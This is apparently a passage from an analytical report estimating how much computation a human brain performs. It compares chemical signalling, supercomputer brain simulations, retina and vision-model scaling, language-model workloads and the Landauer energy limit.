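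Energy use is a poor guide to how much computation a simulation needs, though, because a chemical switch can use far less energy than spikes do. Attaching a phosphate group to a protein, a common way to turn it on or off, uses one molecule of ATP. At one molecule per computation, Bhalla's million computations per second would use a million ATP molecules per second. By Lennie's estimates, a cortical neuron uses about 380 million per second on spikes, nearly 400 times as many. The brain could therefore do a great deal of chemical computation without noticeably affecting its energy use.

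The argument from speed is better, because slow processes usually do less computation per second than fast ones. But in the central estimate, a synapse receives a spike only about once every three seconds, so a chemical process that changes once a second changes more often than spikes arrive, even though it is slow compared with a spike. Eve Marder told Carlsmith that the usual separation between fast and slow processes comes partly from the limits of experiments and models, and that the two interact in real brains. Viswan and Bhalla (2023) write in *Understanding molecular signaling cascades in neural disease using multi-resolution models* that reactions inside neurons take from milliseconds to potentially a lifetime.

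Adam Marblestone suggested that slow processes might be numerous enough to add up to a lot of computation. The table shows how much computation they would involve if every variable in a place affected every other variable there, with two operations per interaction and one update per second.

| Where the slow variables are | 10 variables in each place | 100 variables in each place |
|---|---|---|
| Each 0.1 mm cube of tissue | 3 × 10^11 FLOP/s | 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s |
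| Each neuron | 1.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s | 1.7 × 10^15 FLOP/s |
| Each synapse | 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s | 6 × 10^18 FLOP/s |

Slow signals that spread through the tissue add almost nothing to the estimate, even if there are a hundred of them and they all interact. Slow chemistry that differs from one synapse to the next could require more computation than everything else in the estimate. A hundred variables at every synapse would need 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, three times the top of Carlsmith's range, even if each affected only five others. But a computer may not have to update them every second, and the extra synaptic variables that Kaplanis and colleagues tested at most doubled the running time.

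## What computer simulations of brains have cost to run

Supercomputers have run networks with as many neurons as a human brain. We know how much hardware and time these runs took, whereas other estimates multiply uncertain numbers together. But the runs are a limited guide to the brain's capacity, because the computing they needed depended on how much detail the programmers chose to include, and nobody has shown that any of these networks can do what a brain does.

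### What happens in each time step

Lu, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,012 GPUs. Their software first writes tables of the neurons' properties and connections and divides them among the GPUs, with about six million neurons on each. For every millisecond of simulated time, each GPU then reduces the currents left by earlier spikes, adds random noise, calculates the new voltage of each of its neurons, and records a spike wherever the voltage has reached the threshold. The GPUs send one another their spikes and add the synaptic weights to the inputs of the neurons that receive them. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), another paper on the same platform, also describes this cycle.

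Adding a weight takes one FLOP, but the chip must first fetch the weight from memory, and the neurons that receive a spike may be spread over many GPUs. The arithmetic units are therefore idle much of the time. Some parts of the brain also have far more connections than others, so a few GPUs carry more traffic and slow down the rest. Lu and colleagues cut the heaviest traffic by up to about half by choosing more carefully where to put each neuron and how to route its spikes.

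Much of their simulation's computing time did not depend on how often neurons fired. One second of brain activity took 65 seconds to compute when neurons fired at about 7 Hz and 119 seconds at 30 Hz, so more than four times as many spikes took less than twice as long. A straight line through those two results gives about 49 seconds with no firing at all, so at the central estimate of 0.3 Hz the simulation would still run about 50 times slower than a brain.

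Memory can limit a brain simulation before speed does. Carlsmith reports that Eugene Izhikevich did not have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store all the synaptic weights in a large simulation, so the program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step, which saved memory but required extra arithmetic.

This imbalance has grown. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, every two years peak processor speed has tripled, while the speed at which chips read memory has grown by a factor of 1.6 and the capacity of the links between chips by a factor of 1.4. Over twenty years, these rates multiply processor speed by 59,000, memory speed by 110 and link capacity by 29. Engineers call this gap the memory wall. Programs can reduce the data traffic by processing a synapse only when a spike arrives, but many simulations still update everything at each step.

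### A ladder of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 report for the Future of Humanity Institute lists eleven levels of detail at which a computer might copy a brain. The coarsest treats the brain as a few hundred modules, and the finest includes quantum interactions between molecules. The table shows the eight levels for which they estimated processing speed.

| What the computer tracks | Number of items | Steps per second | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) |
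|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^13 connections | 100 | 10^15 | 50 |
| Spiking neurons | 10^15 connections | 1,000 | 10^18 | 8,000 |
| Voltages and currents inside neurons | 10^15 compartments | 10^4 | 10^22 | 10,000 |
| Metabolism | 10^18 concentrations | 10^4 | 10^25 | 10^6 |
| Proteins | 10^19 concentrations | 10^4 | 10^26 | 10^7 |
| States of protein complexes | 10^20 states | 10^4 | 10^27 | 10^8 |
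| Locations of protein complexes | 10^21 states | 10^6 | 10^30 | 10^9 |
| Single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 10^15 | 10^43 | 3 × 10^14 |

Each speed is meant to be the number of items, times the operations per item, times the steps per second. For metabolism, with 1,000 operations per item, this gives:

10^18 × 1,000 × 10^4 = 10^25 FLOP/s

Two rows do not follow this rule. The figure for spiking neurons should be 10^19, as mentioned earlier, and the figure for voltages and currents looks ten times too high. Sandberg and Bostrom allow 1,000 operations per compartment per millisecond, but in their total they count that amount every tenth of a millisecond. Counting it once per millisecond gives 10^21.

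A factor of ten is small compared with the 28 orders of magnitude that the estimates span, but it affects whether today's machines are fast enough to run a spiking model. LineShine's benchmark speed of 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s is enough by the printed figure but too slow by the corrected one. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, also exceeds 10^18 FLOP/s, but its 5,400 terabytes of fast memory fall short of the 8,000 in the table.

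The ladder does not show which level of detail a simulation needs. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that below some level the details stop mattering, just as physicists can predict how a laser behaves without following each atom. They informally polled participants at their 2007 workshop on where that level might be. The consensus was somewhere from spiking neurons to metabolism, a range of 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought early emulations might need the states or locations of protein complexes.

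The poll is weak evidence. The organisers had invited experts to discuss how to emulate a brain, so people who thought the project hopeless or pointless were probably missing. The participants were also considering a harder goal than matching human performance. John Fiala, a participant, argued that a copy would need at least spiking neurons to capture what is specific to an individual brain. F does not require such a copy. Sandberg's 2014 forecasting model for the Future of Humanity Institute still took the workshop's consensus as its average level of detail.

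Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who directed the Brain Mind Institute in Lausanne, said in 2011 that simulating a human brain down to its cells might be possible by 2023 and would need a machine of about 10^18 FLOP/s (insideHPC, *Digital Brain by 2023?*, 2011). He later gave a figure of 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s, 400 billion times as much, for simulating the brain's molecules in real time. Machines of 10^18 FLOP/s now exist, but no one has yet simulated a human brain cell by cell.

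Recent estimates for simple models disagree too. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that simulating a mouse neuron takes 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s, and its more detailed case divides each neuron into five compartments with Hodgkin–Huxley equations. At the same rate, 86 billion human neurons would need 2.6 × 10^16 to 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. But the report's online summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), puts a human-scale simulation at about 10^19 FLOP/s, or more than 100 million per neuron. Both versions leave out long-term learning, so neither simulated brain could form new memories.

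### What supercomputers have run

In 2009 a team from IBM and Berkeley Lab simulated a billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses, about the size of a cat's cortex. The run used every node and all the memory of Dawn, a supercomputer at a US weapons laboratory, according to Berkeley Lab's *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner*. The headline of Scientific American's *IBM Simulates 4.5 percent of the Human Brain* is misleading, because a billion is just over 1% of the neurons in a whole brain. The article assumes the brain has 20 billion neurons, roughly the number in the cortex alone.

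The table compares three later runs.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Seconds to compute one second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K computer, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | 82,944 processors | 2,400 |
| Lu and colleagues | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | Nearly 10 million | 26 billion | 145,728 nodes | Up to 32 |

RIKEN (2013), the Japanese institute that then housed the K computer, called its run the largest general simulation of a neuronal network to date. The machine could perform about 10^16 FLOP/s, so in 40 minutes it could have performed 2.4 × 10^19 operations, or 2.3 million per synapse. The central estimate given earlier allows three operations per synapse. Nearly all of the gap must come from time spent waiting, general-purpose software and a more complicated model, but the published figures do not show how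 much each contributed. Medical Xpress (2014) reported that the team wanted to test the software and the machine, not to discover anything new about the brain. Each synapse between excitatory neurons took up 24 bytes of memory, according to Gizmodo. At that size, the 3 × 10^14 synapses in the central estimate would need 7,200 terabytes, more than El Capitan's fast memory can hold.

Lu and colleagues matched the number of neurons in a human brain but not the number of synapses. They gave each neuron in the cortex an average of 1,000 inputs and each neuron in the cerebellum 100. Those averages imply 23.9 trillion synapses, half the stated total, perhaps because the total counts two kinds of receptor at each connection. The model also leaves out learning and the time spikes take to travel.

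They based the wiring on brain scans of one of the paper's authors and adjusted the strength of the synapses until the model's activity matched that person's scans. The correlation reached 0.93 for the resting brain. They made these adjustments on a version with 200 million neurons and found that much larger networks produced highly consistent signals. If a network 430 times smaller fits the scans about as well, the fit cannot show that the simulation needed 86 billion neurons.

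They also tested the model on a human task, rating how pleasant pictures were. The researchers worked out from a person's brain scans what signal the visual cortex had received, fed that signal into the model, and let it spread. They then used a statistical formula, fitted to the person's real brain activity, to turn the simulated activity into ratings. These correlated with the person's own ratings at 0.575. This is some evidence that signals spread through the model roughly as they do in the brain, but the person, not the model, saw and judged the pictures.

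The mouse cortex simulation has far fewer neurons but much more detail in each one. It covers 86 connected regions, as the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) describes, and divides every neuron into hundreds of compartments. *CerebroSim* (2026) gives its estimated speed as 7.31 × 10^15 FLOP/s, less than 2% of what Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, achieves on its standard benchmark. If the program kept up that speed for 32 seconds, the arithmetic for each of the model's 9 million neurons comes to:

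7.31 × 10^15 × 32 / (9 × 10^6) ≈ 2.6 × 10^10 FLOP per simulated second

This is about a million times the central estimate of 23,000 FLOP/s per neuron. It happens to be close to the 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s needed for the seven-layer network that imitated a single rat neuron. At this rate, simulating 16 billion human cortical neurons would take about 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s.

Anton Arkhipov, one of the project's leaders, told GeekWire that a similar model of a whole monkey brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on Fugaku. He also warned that a model can run on such a machine and still be inaccurate or incomplete. The mouse model has no plasticity or neuromodulators, and its sensory inputs are crude.

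Researchers are now developing simulations of larger networks for faster machines. *CerebroSim* presents a whole-brain simulator for LineShine at the scale of 100 trillion synapses, about a third of the number in the central estimate. Markus Diesmann, who led the K computer run, is preparing a simulation on JUPITER, an exascale supercomputer in Germany. According to Futurism, his team has shown that a spiking network can be scaled up on that machine to 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, roughly the size of the human cortex.

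### A worm with 302 neurons

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. Researchers published a map of their connections in 1986, and an ordinary home computer is powerful enough to simulate this network. Yet Carlsmith wrote in 2020 that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one in a wide range of contexts. Stephen Larson, who works on the OpenWorm simulation project, told Carlsmith that no model captured even half of the worm's behaviour.

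A Chinese team introduced a better model, BAAIWorm, in 2024. It connects a simulated nervous system to a body with 96 muscles in a simulated environment, so the worm's movement changes what it senses. The model reproduces the zigzag path that real worms take towards a chemical that attracts them. But it includes only 136 of the worm's neurons, and the team checked just five of its neuron models against electrical recordings from real cells.

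Modellers lack data. Researchers have recorded the currents through only a few of the worm's ion channels, so OpenWorm had to borrow values from other species. Randi and colleagues (2023) stimulated neurons with light and recorded how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what the wiring map predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals, including neuropeptides, outside their synapses. As of 2025, no simulation of the worm included neuropeptides. Simulating them would probably add little computation, but a model without them may behave wrongly.

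Another approach is to train artificial networks to predict the worm's neural activity without modeling its biology. Simeon and colleagues (2024) used recordings from 284 worms and could predict about 20 seconds ahead. Judging by how the errors shrank as they added data, predicting around two minutes ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

Models of the fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, have done better in one respect. Researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fly's brain in 2024, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that whole-brain models built on such data have correctly predicted how neurons respond and which circuits control feeding and grooming. Updating every synapse 10,000 times a second, at one FLOP per update, would take only 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, a small fraction of what one modern GPU can do. These successes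 are limited to particular circuits and fall well short of simulating everything a fly does.

### Why a running cost is not an estimate of F

None of these simulations sets an upper limit on F, because none can write software or review scientific papers as well as a person. If one could, the speed of the computer running it would be an upper limit. Adding the missing learning rules or chemical signals might increase the computation needed a little or a great deal.

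The amount of computation used in these runs does not set a lower limit either. The K computer could have performed millions of operations per synapse during its run, but a better program might need far fewer. The runs are better evidence about engineering, since they show that computers can hold and update networks of this size and that the speed of the arithmetic units is a poor guide to how long that will take.

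Researchers would learn more about F from a complete working model of a much simpler animal than from another record-size simulation. Larson suggested to Carlsmith that, once such a model existed, researchers could simplify it step by step to find out how much of the detail its behaviour depends on.

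## Estimates from machines that match part of the brain's work

The functional method takes the speed of a machine that does a brain region's job and divides it by the region's share of the brain. If a program running at 10^10 FLOP/s did everything that 1% of the brain does, the method would give:

10^10 / 0.01 = 10^12 FLOP/s

This method avoids having to decide which details of synapses or dendrites matter, because it compares only what the machine and the region achieve. But it needs a machine whose work is as good as the region's and a believable figure for the region's share of the brain, and both are hard to find.

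### Moravec's retina

The best-known estimate of this kind starts with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec (1998) chose the retina because scientists understand it unusually well and because robot vision programs do similar work.

The retina has about 100 million neurons. Light-sensitive cells pass signals through several kinds of intermediate cells to about a million ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. Each ganglion cell covers one small patch of the image. It signals differences in brightness across the patch, which reveal an edge, or changes over time, which reveal movement. Moravec counted this as a million detections, repeated ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions per detection, so matching the retina would take:

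10^6 × 100 × 10 = 10^9 instructions per second

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so scaling by volume gives 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain. The difference between an instruction and a FLOP is small compared with the other uncertainties.

The largest question is how to scale up from the retina to the whole brain. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that he first scaled by the number of neurons, which gave 10^13, and later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. By the modern count of 86 billion neurons, the brain has only 860 times as many as the retina, so scaling by neurons would give 8.6 × 10^11.

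In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg objected to the use of volume because the two tissues have different structures and constraints. Sandberg preferred a ratio of 1,000 to 10,000, based on neuron counts, and concluded that Moravec's estimate might be ten or a hundred times too small. However, this smaller ratio lowers the estimate to between 10^12 and 10^13.

Moravec replied that evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, using the same energy and materials, so brains should get the most computation out of each unit of volume. But if energy and materials are the limit, energy use may be a better guide than volume. Carlsmith puts the brain's energy use at about 4,000 times the retina's, which would give 4 × 10^12. The retina's weight is also open to dispute. Moravec's ratio relies on a figure of about 0.02 grams, which Kurzweil, in *The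 Singularity Is Near* (2005), describes as the weight of only the part that processes the image. Sarpeshkar puts the whole retina at 0.4 grams, which would make the brain only about 4,000 times as heavy.

Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, made a similar calculation. Many ganglion cells compare the light in a small spot with the light in the ring around it. Merkle allowed 100 additions for each comparison and 100 comparisons a second, so a million cells would need 10^10 additions per second. Merkle's sources gave between 10^10 and 10^12 neurons in the brain, so the total for the brain ranged from 10^12 to 10^14 additions per second. With 86 billion neurons, it would be about 9 × 10^12.

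Merkle's figure for the retina is ten times Moravec's only because Merkle assumed a higher rate. People stop seeing separate images at about ten per second but can notice flicker at up to about 50 per second, so the best rate may lie between the two.

Both calculations leave out much of what a retina does. The retina also adjusts to light levels that vary by a factor of about a billion over a day, anticipates where a moving object will be, and signals when an expected stimulus does not appear. A program that only detected edges and movement would not replace a retina, so 10^9 is probably too low.

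### Networks that predict retinal cells

More recent models are built to predict the signals that ganglion cells send when an animal looks at natural scenes. Carlsmith worked out how much computation two of these models would need for a whole retina.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained a three-layer network to predict the responses of salamander ganglion cells. Its predictions correlated with the real responses at more than 0.7. A perfect model could not do much better, because a retina's responses to the same scene correlate with one another at only about 0.8. Batty and colleagues (2017) trained a two-layer network on primate cells and captured about 80% of the variation that a model could explain.

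The salamander network needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to predict one cell's response. Most of this computation processes the image, so predicting more cells' responses adds little. If the network predicted the responses of 2,500 cells at once, it would need about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell, or 10^13 FLOP/s for a million cells. The primate network uses about 10^5 FLOP every 0.83 milliseconds. If each ganglion cell needed a separate network, the retina would need about 10^14 FLOP/s, which is 100,000 times Moravec's estimate.

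The table shows Carlsmith's estimates for the whole brain, using different ways of scaling up from the retina.

| Scaled by | Brain divided by retina | From Moravec's 10^9 | From the salamander network | From the primate network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10^3 to 10^4 | 10^12 to 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^17 | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| Energy use | 4 × 10^3 | 4 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^17 |
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10^3 to 10^5 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 | 4 × 10^16 to 10^18 | 4 × 10^17 to 10^19 |
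| Synapses | 10^5 to 10^6 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^18 to 10^19 | 10^19 to 10^20 |

The network estimates run from 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s, mostly above Carlsmith's main range of 10^13 to 10^17. They are weak evidence for a higher figure because they depend heavily on how many cells share a network. If every cell needed its own copy of the salamander network, the retina would require 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s instead of 10^13. Nobody has built either model at the scale of a whole retina, so nobody knows how much the cells could share.

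The networks may also do more arithmetic than the task requires. The salamander network uses 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to process a black-and-white image of 50 by 50 pixels. EfficientNet-B2, a program that labels objects in photographs, uses about half as many FLOP/s to process ten images a second, each containing about 60 times as many numbers. Like a retina, it must detect edges. As with the networks that imitate single neurons, predicting every spike may be much harder than doing the cell's useful work.

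On the other hand, both models were given only a narrow set of scenes, and neither adjusts to changes in light. They also predict each cell's firing separately, although the brain may use patterns in how cells fire together. Correcting these faults could increase the computation needed.

Compared with the rest of the brain, the retina also sends signals mostly in one direction, has fewer connections per cell, and probably changes less with experience, which suggests that cortex might need more computation for its size. But Moravec pointed out that evolution may have packed computation unusually densely into the retina because vision is so important to survival, and several retina researchers told Carlsmith that they found scaling up from the retina fairly reasonable.

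### The visual cortex and image classifiers

The visual cortex is a more typical part of the brain, and image classifiers do something like some of its work. EfficientNet-B2 sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, and its five best guesses include the right one about 95% of the time, roughly as often as a person's do. It takes about 10^9 FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so running the program at that speed takes about 10^10 FLOP/s.

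There is some evidence that brains and neural networks trained to classify images process them in similar ways. Units in the early layers of these networks respond to lines and edges at particular angles, as do neurons in V1, the first area of the visual cortex. Cadena and colleagues (2019) used a network trained only to classify objects to predict how neurons in a monkey's V1 would fire. The predictions explained about half of the variation in their firing that the images could account for.

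But the images explained less than 15% of the variation in firing in nearly half of the 307 neurons that the team recorded. Other experiments show that a mouse's movements, and where it thinks it is in a maze, affect activity in its V1. Many neuroscientists therefore reject the idea that each area of the cortex has one job, which makes it hard to say how much of the visual cortex a classifier replaces.

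Carlsmith's rough guess is that V1 has perhaps 0.3% to 3% of the brain's neurons, and the whole visual cortex 1% to 10%. The estimates in the table also allow for the extra computation a classifier would need to match human vision.

| Estimate | Part of the cortex doing the classifier's job | Share of the brain's neurons | Extra computation | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% of the visual cortex | 0.1% to 1% | 10 times | 10^13 to 10^14 |
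| Middle | 1% of the visual cortex | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 times | 10^15 to 10^16 |
| High | 1% of V1 | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 times | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

The factor of 10 roughly accounts for the difference between the classifier's 150,000 input values and the eye's million ganglion cells. The factor of 100 accounts for the extra computation used by a larger classifier that performs better on unfamiliar photographs. Carlsmith admits he made up the factor of 1,000.

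Estimates based on these programs need some allowance for the fact that people see much more than the programs do. People can recognise well over 10,000 kinds of object, and know how far away things are and what to do with them. One efficient program needed 300 times as much computation to locate several objects in a picture as EfficientNet-B2 needs to label the picture. Carlsmith takes the results as weak evidence that an upper figure of 10^17 is not far too low.

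The method also depends on choosing a task that brains do well. Suppose that a person takes ten minutes to multiply two ten-digit numbers mentally and uses 1% of the brain to do it. A computer can do the same multiplication in one FLOP, so the method would put the whole brain at about 0.17 FLOP/s. Vision is a much better task to use, because evolution had hundreds of millions of years to improve it.

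### Hearing, speech and translation

Kurzweil combined a version of Moravec's estimate with two others. Lloyd Watts, who built software modelled on the human auditory system, estimated that locating sounds as well as people do takes 10^11 calculations per second. Kurzweil estimated that this task uses at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, which gives 10^14 calculations per second for the whole brain. The other estimate came from a simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, which needed 10^8 calculations per second, or 10^4 per neuron. At that rate, 10^11 neurons would need 10^15.

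The agreement between these estimates, which Kurzweil cited in support of the method, is only limited evidence for it, because the share of the brain that locates sounds is little more than a guess. The cerebellar figure is also more like the neuron-by-neuron estimates in earlier sections than a measure of what a region achieves. Its 10^4 calculations per neuron are close to the 13,000 FLOP/s of an Izhikevich model. Kurzweil used 10^16 as a more cautious figure when forecasting human-level hardware.

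In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute, the engineer Eric Drexler made similar comparisons with neural networks of the time.

| Task | Machine's FLOP/s | Assumed share of the brain's activity | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying ten images a second | 10^10 | 0.1% | 10^13 |
| Transcribing speech as someone talks | 10^9 | 0.1% | 10^12 |
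| Translating one sentence a second | 10^11 | 1% | 10^13 |

Drexler concluded that a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s probably equals or exceeds the brain's basic capacity. This conclusion does not depend on the exact share of the brain's activity that each task uses. The speech comparison would put the brain above 10^15 FLOP/s only if transcription used less than a millionth of the brain's activity, the equivalent of about 86,000 neurons. For translation, the limit would be a ten-thousandth, or about 8.6 million neurons. Drexler thought such small shares implausible for a wide range of tasks.

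A small share is less implausible if the machine does only a small part of what a person does. Someone who listens to a sentence also notices who is speaking, whether they are upset and whether they are telling the truth, and the brain has no separate capacity reserved for transcribing the words. Drexler acknowledged that the translation program represented meaning in a very limited way. Comparisons with such narrow machines will tend to underestimate the brain's capacity unless the assumed share excludes everything the machine cannot do.

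### Language models

Language models do much broader work than these older programs, which makes their share of the brain's work easier to discuss, if not to measure. They read and write text in tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word on average. For every token, a model uses each of its active parameters in about one multiplication and one addition, so:

FLOP/s = 2 × active parameters × tokens per second

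Only some of a model's parameters may be active for any one token. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025 with downloadable weights, has about a trillion parameters but uses about 32 billion at a time. With 3 × 10^10 active parameters and ten tokens a second, which is faster than people talk, the computation is:

2 × 3 × 10^10 × 10 = 6 × 10^11 FLOP/s

This is about 3,000 times less than the central estimate of 2.0 × 10^15. The formula leaves out the work of comparing each new token with the earlier ones, which can add a lot when the text is long.

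The method gives 6 × 10^12 FLOP/s for the whole brain if a person uses 10% of it for the same work, and 6 × 10^13 if the share is 1%. An estimate of 10^15 would require a share of 0.06%, or about 50 million neurons.

Models of this kind can do demanding work. *PHYRD* (2026) tests whether models can reproduce and extend research in theoretical physics. On 29 of its tasks, Kimi K2.6, a later model in the same series, scored 99 of 153 points. DeepSeek v4 Pro, another Chinese model with downloadable weights, scored 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 140.

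### The computation in a whole task

Comparing speeds token by token overstates the machine's speed, because reasoning models write long passages of working before they answer. Agents, which are models that can use tools such as web search, also have to read papers and the output of their own programs. Dividing the total computation for a whole task by the time a person would take gives a fairer comparison.

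Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent with 3 × 10^10 active parameters reads 2 million tokens and writes 200,000 while solving a problem that takes an expert an eight-hour day, or 28,800 seconds:

2 × 3 × 10^10 × 2.2 × 10^6 ≈ 1.3 × 10^17 FLOP

1.3 × 10^17 / 28,800 ≈ 4.6 × 10^12 FLOP/s

This is nearly eight times the figure for ten tokens a second. If the agent took 100 tries to get one good answer, it would need 4.6 × 10^14, about a quarter of the central estimate for the brain.

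*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) tested agents on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, most of which a world expert could solve in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 98% of the answers right at an average cost of less than $3 per problem. OpenAI has not published the model's size, so nobody outside the company can apply the formula above, but the price suggests a rough upper limit on the computation used. If $3 rents a chip with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s for an hour, which is in line with what older AI chips have cost, the average problem took at most 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would perform that many in an hour.

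The true figure could be well below this, because chips rarely reach their peak speed and the price covers more than computing. It could also be higher, because newer chips do more arithmetic per dollar.

Longer projects cost more. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), which tests agents on physics research from start to finish, GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting took an average of 1.7 hours and $27 per run. At the same exchange rate, $27 pays for nine hours at 10^15 FLOP/s. The most expensive 5% of runs cost at least $91, enough for about 30 hours. By many estimates, a model doing work like this may use about as much computation as a brain does in a day or more.

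### Where the match holds

By late 2026, AI models match or beat experts at many well-defined problems with checkable answers. Chandra and colleagues write that some models may already have surpassed the best human researchers at concrete calculations in physics. They also report that AI agents have solved important open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem. An ordinary brain cannot do this, so F does not have to cover it.

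The problems in *TheoPhysEval* leave out some of a physicist's work, such as deciding which question is worth asking and turning it into something that can be calculated. Most of the problems apply known techniques to a new case. Performance also depends on a model's size and training. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model with downloadable weights, solved only 54% of the problems, so a low running cost for one model is not evidence about what another can do.

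The gap is wider in ordinary paid work. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3% of the projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. The remaining failures don't show whether the model lacked computation or only the right training. If better training alone would fix them, the low estimates could still be right.

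Estimates based on the computation needed to run a model also leave out the computation used to train it. Most agents in *TheoPhysEval* did almost as well without internet access, which suggests that they had memorised much of the physics literature. A model that has memorised a method does not have to work it out again, although the amount of knowledge its parameters can hold depends on storage rather than speed.

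A brain keeps learning while it works, whereas a language model's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends. If a model updated them after every token, its computation would triple by the usual rule for training, from 6 × 10^11 to 1.8 × 10^12 FLOP/s at ten tokens a second. That is a small increase, but current models need far more examples than people do to learn most things. If a model had to practise each new lesson a thousand times to learn it as well as a person does from one attempt, keeping up with a human learner could take more than 10^15 FLOP/s.

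## Energy use and physical limits

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. The limit method combines this figure with a law of thermodynamics to calculate an upper limit of about 10^21 FLOP/s. It requires much less neuroscience than the other methods because it does not start from counts of neurons or synapses, but it still needs some assumptions that do not follow from physics alone.

Some physical limits are too loose to help estimate the brain's capacity. Carlsmith cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most 5 × 10^50 operations per second, with a memory that would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. The minimum energy needed to erase information sets a much tighter limit.

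### The energy needed to erase a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information must release heat. Suppose a memory cell is equally likely to hold 0 or 1, and a machine resets it to 0 whatever it held before. The number of states the cell could be in falls from two to one. Entropy is Boltzmann's constant, k, times the natural logarithm of the number of possible states, so the cell's entropy falls by:

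k ln 2 − k ln 1 = k ln 2

Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2 of entropy. Heat Q released into surroundings at absolute temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T, so Q must be at least kT ln 2, which is called the Landauer limit. *Landauer's Principle* (2016), a page of notes, calls the result "somewhat disputed", but Carlsmith reports that most physicists accept it and that several experiments seem to confirm it.

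The brain's temperature is about 310 kelvin, so the limit and the number of erasures that 20 watts allows are:

1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 2.97 × 10^-21 joules per bit

20 / (2.97 × 10^-21) ≈ 6.7 × 10^21 bits per second

Sandberg's *Energetics of the brain and AI* gives 1.6 × 10^22, more than twice as many, because it puts the limit at 1.3 × 10^-21 joules. The essay states the formula correctly, but its energy figure matches a calculation using the base-10 logarithm of 2 (0.301) instead of the natural logarithm (0.693), so the higher number is probably a mistake.

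The formula applies only to a bit that is equally likely to be in either state and that exchanges heat with surroundings at a single temperature, as David Wolpert points out in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020). A memory cell that holds 0 nine times out of ten contains only 0.47 bits of information, so the minimum energy for resetting it is about half what the formula gives.

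According to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), the limit on the brain's computation depends on the temperature of the blood and skull, because the brain's heat has to leave through them. Cold weather therefore does not raise the limit. Refrigerating the brain would not raise it either. Erasing a bit at 3 kelvin takes about a hundredth as much energy as at 310 kelvin, but even a perfect refrigerator would use the energy saved to pump the heat back up to 310 kelvin.

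### From erased bits to FLOP/s

An ordinary FLOP takes two n-bit numbers and produces one. Unless the computer keeps a copy of an input, this erases at least n bits. The intermediate steps erase more. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the most efficient of several digital multiplier designs erases 8n² bits per multiplication. The table shows how many operations per second a 20-watt computer at body temperature could perform if it operated at the Landauer limit.

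| Bits per number | If each FLOP erases n bits | If each FLOP erases 8n² bits |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.7 × 10^21 | 5.3 × 10^19 |
| 8 | 8.4 × 10^20 | 1.3 × 10^19 |
| 16 | 4.2 × 10^20 | 3.3 × 10^18 |

Carlsmith's figure of 10^21 is the 8-bit result in the middle column, rounded up. Carlsmith gives the last column little weight, because analogue circuits, which represent numbers as currents or voltages, might multiply far more efficiently. An 8-bit multiplication takes about 3,000 transistors in a digital circuit and four to eight in an analogue one.

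These are limits on a computer with the brain's power supply. To turn them into a limit on F, Carlsmith must also assume that a useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit on average, and that one FLOP is enough to reproduce what matters about that operation. If both are true, F is at most 6.7 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

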